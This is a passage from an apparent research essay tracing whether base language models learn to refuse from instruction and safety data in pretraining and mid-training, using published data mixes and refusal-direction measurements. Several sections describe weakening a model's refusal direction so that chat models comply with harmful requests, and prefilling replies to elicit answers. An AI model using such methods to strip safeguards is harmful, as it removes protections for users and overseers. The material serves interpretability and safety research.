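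In its model card, Poolside describes *Laguna M.1-base* as "trained with pre-training only" and says it has no chat template. That base model was therefore not trained on the 18 billion tokens of general chat. Poolside similarly describes a later release, *Laguna S 2.1-base*, as pretrained and not post-trained. Data that a developer reports using in mid-training may be absent from the base checkpoint, so one has to check which checkpoint the developer released.

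Leaving out the chat mix may not have removed all instructions. The pretraining mix for Laguna XS.2, the smaller model, included 1.4% "instruction-like" data. Poolside trained the model on more than 30 trillion tokens, so that share is over 400 billion tokens, about seven times the entire mid-training stage. Poolside also generated multi-turn chats about code for pretraining. In mid-2026, Poolside listed a base version of M.1 on its download page but none of XS.2, so outsiders could not test the base model whose data mix it had published.

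A model can read instruction data without learning a particular chat template, so testing it with that template is a poor way to detect such data. Poolside added special tokens for the assistant's turn before pretraining, gave them random starting values, and left those values unchanged until mid-training. Until then, the model had learned nothing about these tokens, however many conversations it had read in other formats. In the larger model, the untrained tokens destabilised mid-training, so Poolside had to give them better starting values.

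### A safety subset in the annealing mix

Soofi S is a clearer case of data with a safety label reaching a base model. Its annealing pool includes Nemotron-SFT-Safety-v1, a dataset of 30 million tokens. The developers used it twice, so it accounts for 60 million out of 6.3 trillion tokens, or about 0.001%.

The dataset probably contains refusals, judging by NVIDIA's account of its safety data, though the name alone doesn't establish this. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA collected unsafe prompts from four public datasets and balanced them with safe ones. It then added instructions to the unsafe prompts so that a model would write suitable refusals, and filtered the responses with a safety classifier. For prompts about self-harm, the instructions encouraged the model to mention suicide-prevention helplines. NVIDIA used this data in post-training, and none of the fifteen categories in its pretraining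 corpus is a safety category. If NVIDIA made the dataset in Soofi S the same way, another developer's base model has been trained on NVIDIA's safety-tuning data.

It is uncertain whether such a small share has any effect. If the average example has 300 tokens, the dataset would hold about 100,000, while Kim and Kim taught a base model to refuse almost all harmful requests with only 256 examples. But in their experiment one example in five was about safety, and no further training followed that could weaken the effect. In Soofi S, the examples were spread evenly through trillions of tokens of other text while the learning rate fell a hundredfold.

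Soofi S and Nemotron 3 Nano have the same architecture, so comparing their base checkpoints would be a simple first test. If only Soofi S refused harmful requests and referred people to helplines, that would suggest the added datasets were the cause. The comparison could not show whether the safety subset was responsible, though, because Soofi S also has more German text and NVIDIA's chat data. Testing the subset's effect would require repeating the annealing phase without it and keeping everything else the same.

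### Filtering

Filtering a corpus can raise its refusal rate without adding any refusals. Suppose a corpus contains 100 forum threads where someone asks for something dangerous. In 20 the reply is a refusal, in 60 it is an answer, and in 20 people change the subject. If a filter removes 50 of the threads with answers, 20 of the remaining 50 threads contain refusals, so the share of refusals doubles from 20% to 40%.

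Filtering makes a base model refuse more often only if it removes the dangerous answers and leaves the refusals. A filter that removes every page on a dangerous topic also removes the refusals, and the resulting model may know too little to answer or may wander off the subject. Its attack success rate would fall, but so might its refusal rate. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes safety filtering of the pretraining data, which could have had either effect. One way to tell these effects apart is to begin the model's reply with "Sure, here is how". If the model can continue with correct details, it has the knowledge and was declining to use it.

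Quality filters may have a similar influence, even when safety is not their purpose. Poolside rated web pages from 0 to 5 by their value for training, and a rating of 1 covers pages with toxic patterns, misinformation or severe logical errors. Its final filter removed 25.8% of web samples and ranked the rest by properties such as educational value and information density. Droste and colleagues left out 4.3 trillion tokens of medium-quality web text. Educational pages are closer to an assistant's style than forum quarrels are, so these choices may make a base model sound more like an assistant. Poolside kept some lower-quality pages for variety, which would weaken the effect.

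Filters also make mistakes. NVIDIA's quality classifiers gave high scores to some translated pages that contained little besides everyday conversations and advertisements. NVIDIA noticed this only after training had begun. Before publishing the dataset, it ran another filter that removed about 10.6% of the tokens. Anyone who searches the public version for refusals is therefore searching a cleaner corpus than the one the model was trained on.

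### Learning to refuse and learning to start

More than one source can contribute to the same refusal. Wang and colleagues found evidence that mathematical reasoning can also have more than one source. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the mid-training data for Olmo 3 7B, and the base model solves many more problems if a researcher starts its reply with that word. To test whether the data caused this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mid-training mix and retrained the model from the same earlier checkpoint.

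After the change, "Chicken" worked as a cue for reasoning. When the researchers started replies with it, accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. "Okay" still worked when they supplied it, because the model had begun to associate it with reasoning before mid-training. But the model had almost stopped generating it on its own. After its usual lead-in, the probability of "Okay" fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005.

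Mid-training changed how often the model said "Okay" much more than it changed what followed the word. To change what followed, the researchers had to give "Okay" a new use. When they placed it before questions throughout the mix, the model responded to "Okay" by writing a question of its own, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

Refusals could have the same two parts. Most base models can probably finish a refusal once they have started one, as the experiment by Qi and colleagues suggested. A small amount of safety data might make a model much more likely to start one. If so, the model learned how to refuse from ordinary text and when to start from safety data, and neither source alone would explain the refusal rate.

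In a separate case study on safety, Wang and colleagues report that different openings lead to distinct refusal and compliance behaviours, which correspond to different types of training data. This correspondence supports the idea that refusals have identifiable sources in the corpus, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with "chicken" because it doesn't show that the data caused the behaviours. A direct test would replace "I'm sorry" in the refusals of a mid-training mix with an arbitrary phrase and check whether the model began to refuse with that phrase.

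### Does next-token training keep a model "base"?

Some people hold that a model trained on this data is still a base model. It still learns by predicting text token by token, and nobody rewards it for pleasing a user or penalises it for a harmful answer. The web has always contained requests and responses, including exam papers, help pages and advice columns, so a model that had never seen any would be a strange baseline. There is also no obvious threshold, since it is hard to say why 1.4% of instruction-like data would be acceptable but 8.5% or 30% would not.

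The label "base model" can reasonably be defended here, since developers need a name for the checkpoint from which post-training starts. Droste and colleagues call Soofi S a base model but openly describe its instruction data, so readers of their report know what "base" means in this case. They included the data partly to make the later move to fine-tuning less abrupt.

The defence supports only one of the three meanings of "before safety tuning", which is that the model refuses before the stage its developer calls post-training. That is true whatever the corpus contains. The defence does not show that the model had seen no examples written to teach refusal, or no chatbot text. Both claims could still be true of a model trained on instructions, for example if people had written all of the data and it contained only solved equations. But that would depend on the data, not on the training objective.

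Whether a refusal counts as coming before post-training depends on which checkpoint the developer calls the base model. Poolside released a base checkpoint from before the training stage with 30% general chat. If it had released the checkpoint from the end of that stage as the base model, any refusals learned from the chat data would have counted as refusals before post-training.

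## Olmo 3: instruction data in a fully published mix

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with its data, code and checkpoints from every stage, so anyone can look up which instructions reached the base model and when. For most base models, researchers can only piece together the training data from the developer's report. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each trained in three stages before its base release.

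### Three stages before the base release

The first stage covers 5.93 trillion tokens for the 7B model and 5.5 trillion for the 32B model. About 76% of the tokens come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. The developers held back what they call task data, such as question-answer pairs and chat. They had too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens, and it affects benchmark scores so strongly that it could have distorted their comparisons of other data sources.

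The task data comes in during mid-training, which runs for 100 billion tokens on a collection called the Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix.

| Material in the mid-training mix | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and academic PDFs | 32.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Questions and answers based on Reddit, Wikipedia and web pages | 13.9% |
| Thinking traces | 8.3% |
| Flan | 5.0% |
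| Tülu 3 fine-tuning set | 1.1% |

The mix has nine sets of thinking traces, which are passages of step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The last four rows of the table add up to about 28%, close to the 30% upper estimate for Soofi S. Some of the synthetic mathematics is also written as conversations between students.

Few of these sources are likely to contain many refusals. Flan's 14.8 million documents are mostly routine tasks, and the Reddit set consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The developers ran safety checks on the existing thinking traces they collected and filtered for passages in which a model openly refers to itself. The Tülu 3 set, the smallest in the table, is the one that probably includes data written to teach refusal.

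The learning rate was fairly high when training on this data began. The 7B model finished pretraining at a rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the peak rate. Mid-training started at about 0.0002, nearly seven times as high, and the rate then fell linearly to zero. Instructions near the start of mid-training could therefore change the weights more than web pages at the end of pretraining.

The third stage teaches the model to handle long documents. It runs for 50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B model, and about 66% of those tokens come from the mid-training mix. If the developers sampled that mix evenly, the 7B model saw about a third of its mid-training data again, including Tülu examples. The developers also used an earlier chat model, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, to write quizzes, dialogues and other exercises, which they inserted into academic PDFs. The resulting documents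 make up about 16% of the stage.

The developers released the model from the third stage as Olmo 3 Base. It had already gone through two stages that included instruction data, although the developers count neither as post-training.

### Does the sample include safety data?

The Tülu 3 set comes from the institute's earlier work on post-training. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) assembled 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. The three safety sources are WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, with 50,000 prompts each, and CoCoNot, with 10,983. Leaving them out lowered the fine-tuned model's safety score from 93.1 to 74.7. Much of the score must therefore have come from elsewhere, perhaps from refusals in the general chat data or from the base model.

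Before mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues reformatted this set and added examples that the Tülu 3 team had created but left out of its final version, which brought the pool to 1.95 million documents. They sampled 1.45 million documents from this pool. They do not mention removing safety sources, although they do describe a safety filter for the thinking traces.

The safety sources therefore probably remained in the sample. This is an inference, because Ettinger and colleagues do not break the expanded pool down by source. A search of the published files would show whether the safety sources are there.

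Such a search is practical. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), an outside team searched a 1% sample of the Dolmino mix for benchmark questions. The Tülu part is 1.1% of the mix, so searching all of it would involve about as much text as that team's sample.

### Estimating the number of refusals

The published figures allow a rough estimate until somebody counts the safety examples. The three safety sources total 110,983 examples, or 11.8% of the final Tülu 3 set. The low estimate below assumes that none of the examples added later concerned safety. The high estimate assumes that the added examples included safety examples at the same rate as the final set.

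| Step | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in the final Tülu 3 set | 110,983 | 110,983 | None, since Lambert and colleagues give the counts |
| Safety share of the expanded pool | 5.7% | 11.8% | The pool kept every safety example, and the additions contained none (low) or 11.8% (high) |
| Safety examples among 1.45 million sampled documents | 83,000 | 171,000 | Even sampling, with one example per document |
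| Refusals among them | 21,000 | 86,000 | A quarter (low) or half (high) of the responses refuse |

The last assumption is the weakest, because safety data also includes harmless requests, which teach a model not to refuse too much. *WildGuard* (2024) describes the training part of WildGuardMix as a mixture of harmful and benign prompts, with both refusals and compliant answers. The fraction of refusals in the sampled documents could be below a quarter or above a half. Even if it were a tenth, the mix would contain more than 8,000 refusals.

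A phrase count gives a partial check on the estimate of 21,000. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that "as an AI language model" occurs about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the Tülu 3 set. At that rate, the 1.1 billion tokens in the mid-training mix would contain roughly 2,600 to 3,200 occurrences. That is far below the estimate, but many refusals do not use the phrase, and some answers use it without refusing.

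### How large a dose is that?

The best-known test of how much safety data a model needs is a fine-tuning study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot, turned them into instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, mostly refusals. They then mixed 100 to 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three base models, including LLaMA 7B, on each mixture.

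As few as 100 safety examples made the replies less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made a substantial difference. With 2,000, the model treated more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", as unsafe.

Olmo 3's mid-training mix contains an estimated 20 to 170 times as many refusals as the 500 to 1,000 safety examples in the effective mixtures tested by Bianchi and colleagues, but they are a far smaller share of the data. Safety examples made up 2.4% to 4.8% of those mixtures, while the estimated refusals make up between 0.009% and 0.036% of the 236 million documents in Olmo 3's mix.

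The more relevant comparison depends on how the model learns from mixed text. If the effect of refusals depends on their share of the whole mix, including web pages and code, that share is tiny and the effect might be too. But a model could learn how to answer requests mainly from documents that look like requests and responses. Within the Tülu sample, refusals make up an estimated 1.4% to 5.9% of documents, very close to the range that worked for Bianchi and colleagues. Flan and the question-answer sets would lower that share if the model treats them as the same kind of text.

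The training conditions also differ. Bianchi and colleagues trained on their data up to four times and adjusted only a small set of added weights. They also used the same labels for instructions and responses throughout training, and no later stage could weaken what the model had learned. Olmo 3's developers updated all the weights, mixed in far more ordinary text and repeated part of the data in the third stage. These differences don't all change the effect in the same direction, so the fine-tuning result can't be used to predict a refusal rate.

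Two other comparisons suggest that the amount of safety data is at least not negligible. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports that its chat model began to generalise from safe demonstrations early in development, after only a few thousand of them. If the safety examples in the Tülu sample are of average length, they come to at least 60 million tokens. Soofi S's mix had about the same number of tokens from its safety dataset but was 63 times the size.

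Mid-training in Olmo 3 added millions of helpful answers along with the refusals, and the helpful answers may make the model refuse less. In the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, the base model LLaMA 7B refused about half of the harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ordinary instructions alone, and of the first 50 replies to malicious instructions that they read, 44 were unsafe. The two experiments used different requests and prompts, but the contrast suggests that helpful examples can weaken refusals a model learned from web text.

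### Why the instructions contain no chat markers

Ettinger and colleagues joined the messages in each Tülu example with blank lines. An invented example would look like this in the training text:

> How can I get into my neighbour's email account?
>
> I can't help with that. If you are worried about something they sent you, you could speak to them or contact the police.

Olmo 3's developers chose this format after comparing it with the usual chat template, whose markers are special tokens. A model trained on the version with special tokens kept producing those tokens in its output. Its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 49.43 to 0, and its score on CruxEval, a test of predicting what code does, fell from 32.89 to 18.91. This was mostly because the stray tokens prevented the scoring program from finding the model's answers, not because the model had forgotten its arithmetic.

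The developers then tried a template that used ordinary text in place of the special tokens. With it, the model scored 46.02 and 29.65, only slightly below its scores with plain formatting, so the problem was the new tokens, which the model had never seen in pretraining, rather than the template itself. The developers still removed the template because they did not want a base model to produce such markers.

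As with Nemotron 3 Nano, prompting the base model with a chat template is therefore a poor test of whether it was trained on dialogues. A fairer test would put a blank line after the request and let the model continue, as in the Tülu examples. But a blank line also separates paragraphs in ordinary documents, so the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The format may also help explain why the spacing and punctuation around "Okay" mattered so much when Wang and colleagues tested Olmo 3 7B. A blank line often marks the start of a response in the mid-training data, so removing it might take away a cue the model learned there.

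### The run without instructions or thinking traces

Ettinger and colleagues also tested what the instructions and thinking traces contribute to a base model. They ran mid-training twice, for 100 billion tokens each time, once with a full mix and once with other material replacing both kinds of data.

| Test area | Without instructions and thinking traces | Full mix |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 48.8 | 50.7 |
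| Mathematics | 43.1 | 48.7 |
| Code | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| Filling gaps in code | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| Science multiple choice | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Other multiple choice | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| Answering questions in free text | 66.7 | 68.1 |

The full mix did better in every area, with the largest gain in mathematics. These gains explain why a developer with no interest in safety would still include post-training data in a base model. The refusals may be in the mix only because they were part of a fine-tuning set that the developers wanted for other reasons.

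The comparison is close to the experiment needed to answer the question of refusal, but the developers did not report refusal rates for the two models. A difference would have been hard to interpret anyway, because they removed the instructions and the thinking traces together. The test also used an intermediate version of the mix and an earlier pretraining checkpoint, so the numbers would not apply exactly to the released model.

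Two exploratory runs from the same project would be more useful for this purpose. The first used a mix with more web text, question-answer data and instructions but no mathematics, code or thinking traces. The second used more mathematics, code and thinking traces but no question-answer or instruction data. If the second model refused about as often as the first, the Tülu examples would be an unlikely source of most refusals. If only the first refused, they would be a likely source. But the two models differ greatly in ability, with mathematics scores of 27.5 and 60.8, so a researcher would also need to check that both understood the requests.

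### Chatbot influence in the first stage

The first stage still contains some machine-written text, even though the developers held back chat data. Its web pages come from 104 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. When the developers found near-identical pages, they kept the most recent copy, which slightly favors later crawls. They also removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, but a stock refusal is usually shorter than that, so many copies could remain.

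The filter for web quality is a less obvious source of influence. Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to tell good pages from ordinary ones. Its examples of good text came from four collections:

- OpenHermes-2.5, a set of instructions and responses
- ELI5, in which people ask for simple explanations on Reddit
- UltraChat-200k, a set of chatbot dialogues
- WildChat-1M, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT

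Its examples of ordinary text came from a general web corpus. A page could therefore score highly by resembling a chatbot's answers, even if no chatbot had written it.

Within each topic, the developers used these scores to discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeat the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. A forum page with a pasted ChatGPT conversation might well have scored highly, in which case the model could have been trained on it several times. The main web portion of the mid-training mix came from the top 10% of pages by the same scores.

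None of this shows that the classifier favoured refusals. Most of the conversations in its training data were presumably helpful, so it probably scored clear explanations higher than apologetic refusals. But a model that learns to write like an assistant may also learn to refuse some requests.

Some evidence suggests that chatbot text on the web has little effect at this stage. *Who Put the I in AI?* tracked a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model through pretraining to see when it began to describe itself the way an assistant does. The measure of assistant-like self-description stayed flat across four trillion tokens, although the corpus contained chatbot transcripts. The result comes from a smaller and older model, and refusal may develop differently from self-description. It is also a reason to measure the first-stage checkpoint before assuming that its web text taught it to behave like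 a chatbot.

### Which checkpoints to compare

To isolate the effect of mid-training, a researcher should compare the 7B checkpoints from the end of the first and second stages. The 7B model suits this better than the 32B because its mid-training was a single run. For the 32B, the developers averaged the weights of two mid-training runs, and later averaged three checkpoints from the long-context stage. The same 7B pair would also suit measurements of refusal inside the model.

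The more common comparison starts from the released base model. *Represented but misread*, for example, treats Olmo 3 Base as the "pretrained model" and follows three lines of post-training from it. This works well for finding out what post-training changes, but it can't show what mid-training changed, because Olmo 3 Base has already been through mid-training.

Some of the same data may appear in both mid-training and supervised fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, which includes 10,957 examples from CoCoNot, almost as many as in the Tülu 3 set. If the base model was already trained on most of these examples, the gap between it and the fine-tuned model understates the total effect of safety data on the model. One line of post-training, called RL-Zero, skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly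 to the base model. Refusals in the resulting model could still come from fine-tuning data that was used in mid-training.

A comparison of the first two stages would not control for several factors. During mid-training, the second stage, the 7B model's mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9, so the later checkpoint may refuse more often because it is better at interpreting requests. The learning rate fell to zero only in this stage, which also added newer web pages, some collected as late as June 2025. A sharp rise in refusals would suggest that mid-training as a whole was responsible, but any of these changes might have contributed.

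A better control would repeat mid-training from the first-stage checkpoint without the documents from the three safety sources. The developers report that the 7B run took about 25 hours on 128 GPUs, which would cost around $6,500 at the $2 per GPU-hour they use for their estimates. The institute also published a 10-billion-token sample of the mix, which would cut the cost of a first attempt to about a tenth.

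If the retrained model still refused requests, the safety sources would not be necessary for refusals, which could instead come from general chat data in the Tülu set, chatbot text in the web pages, or text of people turning each other down. If refusals largely disappeared, the safety sources would be the main cause in this model, although it might still have learned how to phrase a refusal from the earlier web text.

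## Refusal directions measured in base checkpoints

If safety data in mid-training taught a base model to refuse, part of the mechanism its chat version uses to refuse should already be present before post-training. Researchers have looked for this mechanism by comparing the activations of base and chat models. Their results disagree, partly because they used different prompts and read the activations at different tokens. The most detailed measurements come from Olmo 3, whose data mix is public.

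### How researchers compute a refusal direction

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list at every layer. In Olmo 3 7B, each list has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages. At layer $l$ and token position $i$, it is

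$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

where $H$ is the set of harmful prompts, $S$ is the set of harmless ones and $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction would be (2, 0), because the two sets differ only in the first number.

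The formula picks up any difference between the two sets of prompts. Requests for malware differ from everyday instructions in topic and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness, so a model that can tell them apart will have such a direction even if it never refuses anything. To find out whether a direction matters for refusal, researchers weaken or strengthen it while the model runs and count the refusals. In each of 13 chat models, Arditi and colleagues found one direction that they could weaken to make the model comply with harmful requests or strengthen to make it refuse harmless ones.

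To compare directions from two models, researchers usually compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{s}) = \frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For (2, 0) and (1, 1), the cosine is 0.71. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so even a small cosine can be larger than expected by chance.

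A high cosine between two models' refusal directions means that the models separate harmful from harmless prompts in a similar way. It doesn't show whether either model uses its direction to refuse, or which training data produced that direction. A low cosine can mean that post-training changed the model, or that the researcher used different prompts, layers or tokens for the two models.

### The chat model's direction in base models

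Arditi and colleagues asked in an appendix whether fine-tuning creates the refusal direction or uses an existing one. They took the directions from four chat models and ran the corresponding base models on harmful and harmless instructions. Each base model's activations had high cosine similarity with its chat model's direction on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones, much like the chat model's own activations. The researchers concluded that the base model already has this representation and that safety fine-tuning repurposes it.

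They did not compute a separate direction for each base model, so the result doesn't show that the base and chat directions are alike. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the base model's own direction and $\mathbf{d}$ is the chat model's, the gap between the base model's two averages along $\mathbf{d}$ is $\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert\cos(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{d})$. A base model that strongly separates the two kinds of prompt can therefore show a clear gap along the chat direction even when the cosine is small.

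The choice of token also limits the result. Arditi and colleagues gave the base models no chat template and measured activations at a line break added after each instruction. This avoided markers the models might not have learned, but after a request and a line break, a base model may be about to continue the request rather than answer it. The chat direction for Llama-3 8B came from a different token, the marker that ends the user's turn.

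The appendix calls base models "essentially just next-token predictors" and doesn't discuss what data they had seen. It states that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but Yu and colleagues later found that Llama-3-8B, the appendix's example, refused nearly half. The experiment shows that some base models distinguish harmful from harmless requests along the same direction as their chat versions. A model could learn that distinction from ordinary text about crime and danger, without any examples of refusal.

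In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues computed refusal directions from both the base and the chat models, using 32 pairs of instructions. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, strengthening the refusal direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and the chat model's direction had much the same effect as the base model's own. Weakening the direction almost stopped the base models from refusing. The researchers concluded that chat fine-tuning reinforces a mechanism that these two models already use.

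LLaMA 1 7B gave a different result. Strengthening a refusal direction still produced refusals, but weakening it did not stop the base model from refusing. Vicuna, the chat version, stopped refusing when its own direction was weakened, but not when the base model's was. Kissane and colleagues suggested that refusal in the LLaMA 1 base model might not depend on a single direction.

LLaMA 1 is the only one of the three models trained entirely on data from before ChatGPT, so chatbot text or safety data in the newer corpora could explain the difference. LLaMA 1's lower ability could also explain it, just as it could explain the style of the model's refusals.

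### The base model's direction in chat models

Llama 3.1, released in 2024, doesn't fit a simple division between models from before and after ChatGPT. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, Meta's Instruct model, and a version post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning on Tülu 3, the dataset that Olmo 3's developers sampled for mid-training. The base model's direction had a "very low cosine similarity" with the other two.

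Weakening the Llama 3.1 base model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. In this respect it resembles LLaMA 1, although it is as recent as Gemma 2. The date of a corpus is therefore not enough to predict whether a base model refuses in the same way as its chat version. Meta has not released Llama 3.1's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it contained fewer instructions or refusals than the data for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2.

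Du and colleagues also tested whether the base model's direction affects refusal in post-trained models. Kissane and colleagues had mostly done the reverse with Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, using the chat model's direction in the base model. The table shows the share of harmful requests each post-trained model refused.

| Post-trained model | Unchanged | Own direction weakened | Base model's direction weakened |
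|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on Tülu 3 | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat version | 85% | 4% | 13% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction has limited effect afterwards. This describes Llama and Gemma well but is too strong for Qwen, where weakening the base model's direction removed most refusals. Strengthening it had a smaller effect, raising the Qwen chat model's refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 27%, compared with 68% when the researchers used the chat model's own direction.

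The Gemma result qualifies the earlier claim that fine-tuning reinforces an existing mechanism. The chat model's direction can control refusals in the Gemma base model, but the chat model barely depends on the base model's direction. Post-training must have added something that the base model's direction doesn't capture. Of the base models tested, Qwen 1.5 is the one whose refusals most resemble its chat version's. Training on chat data before release would explain both this resemblance and the model's easy handling of the chat template, but Alibaba has not confirmed such training.

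The low cosine for Llama is harder to interpret because Du and colleagues measured the three versions differently. They gave the base model plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and the other two their official chat templates. They also chose the most effective token for each model, which was the fourth from the end for the base model, the second from the end for the fine-tuned version and the last for Instruct. Some of the difference between the directions may come from these choices.

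Du and colleagues also measured a "truthfulness direction", the difference between average activations on true and false statements. By contrast, this direction was very similar in the base and post-trained models. But the comparison was also much fairer than the one for Llama's refusal direction, because they gave every Llama model the same bare statements and read the last token at the same layer. For Gemma's refusal direction, they used the last token, the same layer and nearly the same prompt in both versions. The weak effect of Gemma's base refusal direction is therefore better evidence of a real change than the low cosine for Llama.

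A base model may already have learned something about refusing even if post-training really does change its refusal direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B from their base checkpoints, using three training methods and overlapping safety data. In all three families, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those the other two methods produced. Models can therefore learn to refuse from much the same examples and end up with different directions, so post-training could also move a direction that a base model had learned from safety data.

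### A weak precursor in Olmo 3

Researchers know what data the Olmo 3 base model was trained on. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that refusals in Olmo 3 7B Instruct depended mainly on a narrow signal that a request is harmful, while the model's moral judgements drew on a broader range of moral content. Reblitz-Richardson also checked whether the refusal direction existed before post-training.

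The base checkpoint was the released Olmo 3 7B base model, so it had already trained on the Tülu examples, probably including tens of thousands of refusals. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the comparison model, Instruct, had also gone through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, a second round of fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples, preference training on about 260,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning.

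Reblitz-Richardson used 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts and read the layer 16 activations at the control token just before the header that introduces the assistant's reply. The cosine similarity between the base and Instruct refusal directions was 0.155.

| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two random directions, if activations varied equally in every dimension | 0.012 |
| Random directions matched to the model's activations, 95th percentile | 0.070 |
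| Refusal direction in the base model and in Instruct | 0.155 |
| Minimum that Reblitz-Richardson required to call the direction inherited | 0.50 |

The matched null is the fairer baseline because activations vary far more along some dimensions than others, and directions drawn from the same uneven pattern line up more often than purely random ones. About 95% of the matched directions had a cosine below 0.070, roughly half the measured value.

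The low cosine between the base and Instruct directions is unlikely to be a sampling error. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.147 to 0.162, and directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. A cosine of 0.155 is an angle of about 81 degrees, so only about 2.4% of the squared length of the Instruct direction lies along the base direction.

The model's activations vary very little along the Instruct direction, which ranks in the lowest tenth of comparable directions by variance, while the base direction ranks at about the 37th percentile. The base direction, unlike the Instruct direction, overlaps slightly more with moral content than chance would predict. Reblitz-Richardson calls the Instruct direction "a fresh post-training construction" with a weak precursor in the base model.

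The paper contrasts this result with the model's representation of moral content, for which it reports a cosine of 0.999. That figure describes how far the representation had settled by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then lowered the cosine to 0.757, which is the better figure to compare with 0.155. The difference is still large, but Reblitz-Richardson measured moral content by averaging over the words of a text and measured refusal at a single template marker. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, too, the representation that seemed stable was the one measured on ordinary text.

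### Why the flat curve misses mid-training

Reblitz-Richardson also measured the refusal direction at 13 checkpoints from stage 3, the long-context stage. Its cosine with the later Instruct direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. The base direction settled over the same period, as its cosine with its own final state rose from 0.93 to 1. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that the base direction does not drift towards the Instruct direction late in pretraining.

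Stage 3 follows mid-training, so the model had already seen most of the instruction data by the first of the 13 checkpoints. The curve would look the same whether mid-training had doubled the cosine from 0.07 to 0.14 or the cosine had already been 0.14 before mid-training began.

Stage 3 reused part of the mid-training mix, so the model probably saw some of the instructions a second time. The cosine barely changed, which is limited evidence about the effect of repetition. We can infer little from this about the effect of the first exposure, because it could already have taught the model what there was to learn from those examples.

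### Did the instruction data install the later mechanism?

Taken at face value, the low cosine suggests that mid-training did not build the refusal mechanism Instruct uses. The base model had been trained on millions of requests with responses, probably including many refusals, yet its direction had little in common with Instruct's. If post-training had only strengthened a mechanism built in mid-training, the cosine should be much higher. Supporters of this reading can also point out that the measurement used many prompts and a carefully matched baseline.

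The main objection is that Reblitz-Richardson read the activations at a token from the chat template, while the instruction data in mid-training had only a blank line before each response. Measuring at that token could miss a refusal mechanism in the base model.

Labunets worked out how training on refusals changes activations in a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, and the result gives a reason to take this objection seriously. When a model trains on a refusal, the loss on the reply's first token pushes the final-layer activation just before the reply towards that token's output vector. That position is part of the template in chat fine-tuning, but it was a blank line in Olmo 3's mid-training. Refusals in mid-training could therefore have changed what the model does after a blank line while having little effect at the template's markers.

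How much this matters depends on how Reblitz-Richardson prompted the base model, which the paper does not specify. The paper lists the same "decision token" for both models. The base model may have received the chat template, whose markers it had never trained on, or plain text, in which case the token cannot have been the same. The close agreement between halves of the prompts shows that the base model carried consistent information about the request to the decision token, but not that it would use this information to answer a request in a familiar format.

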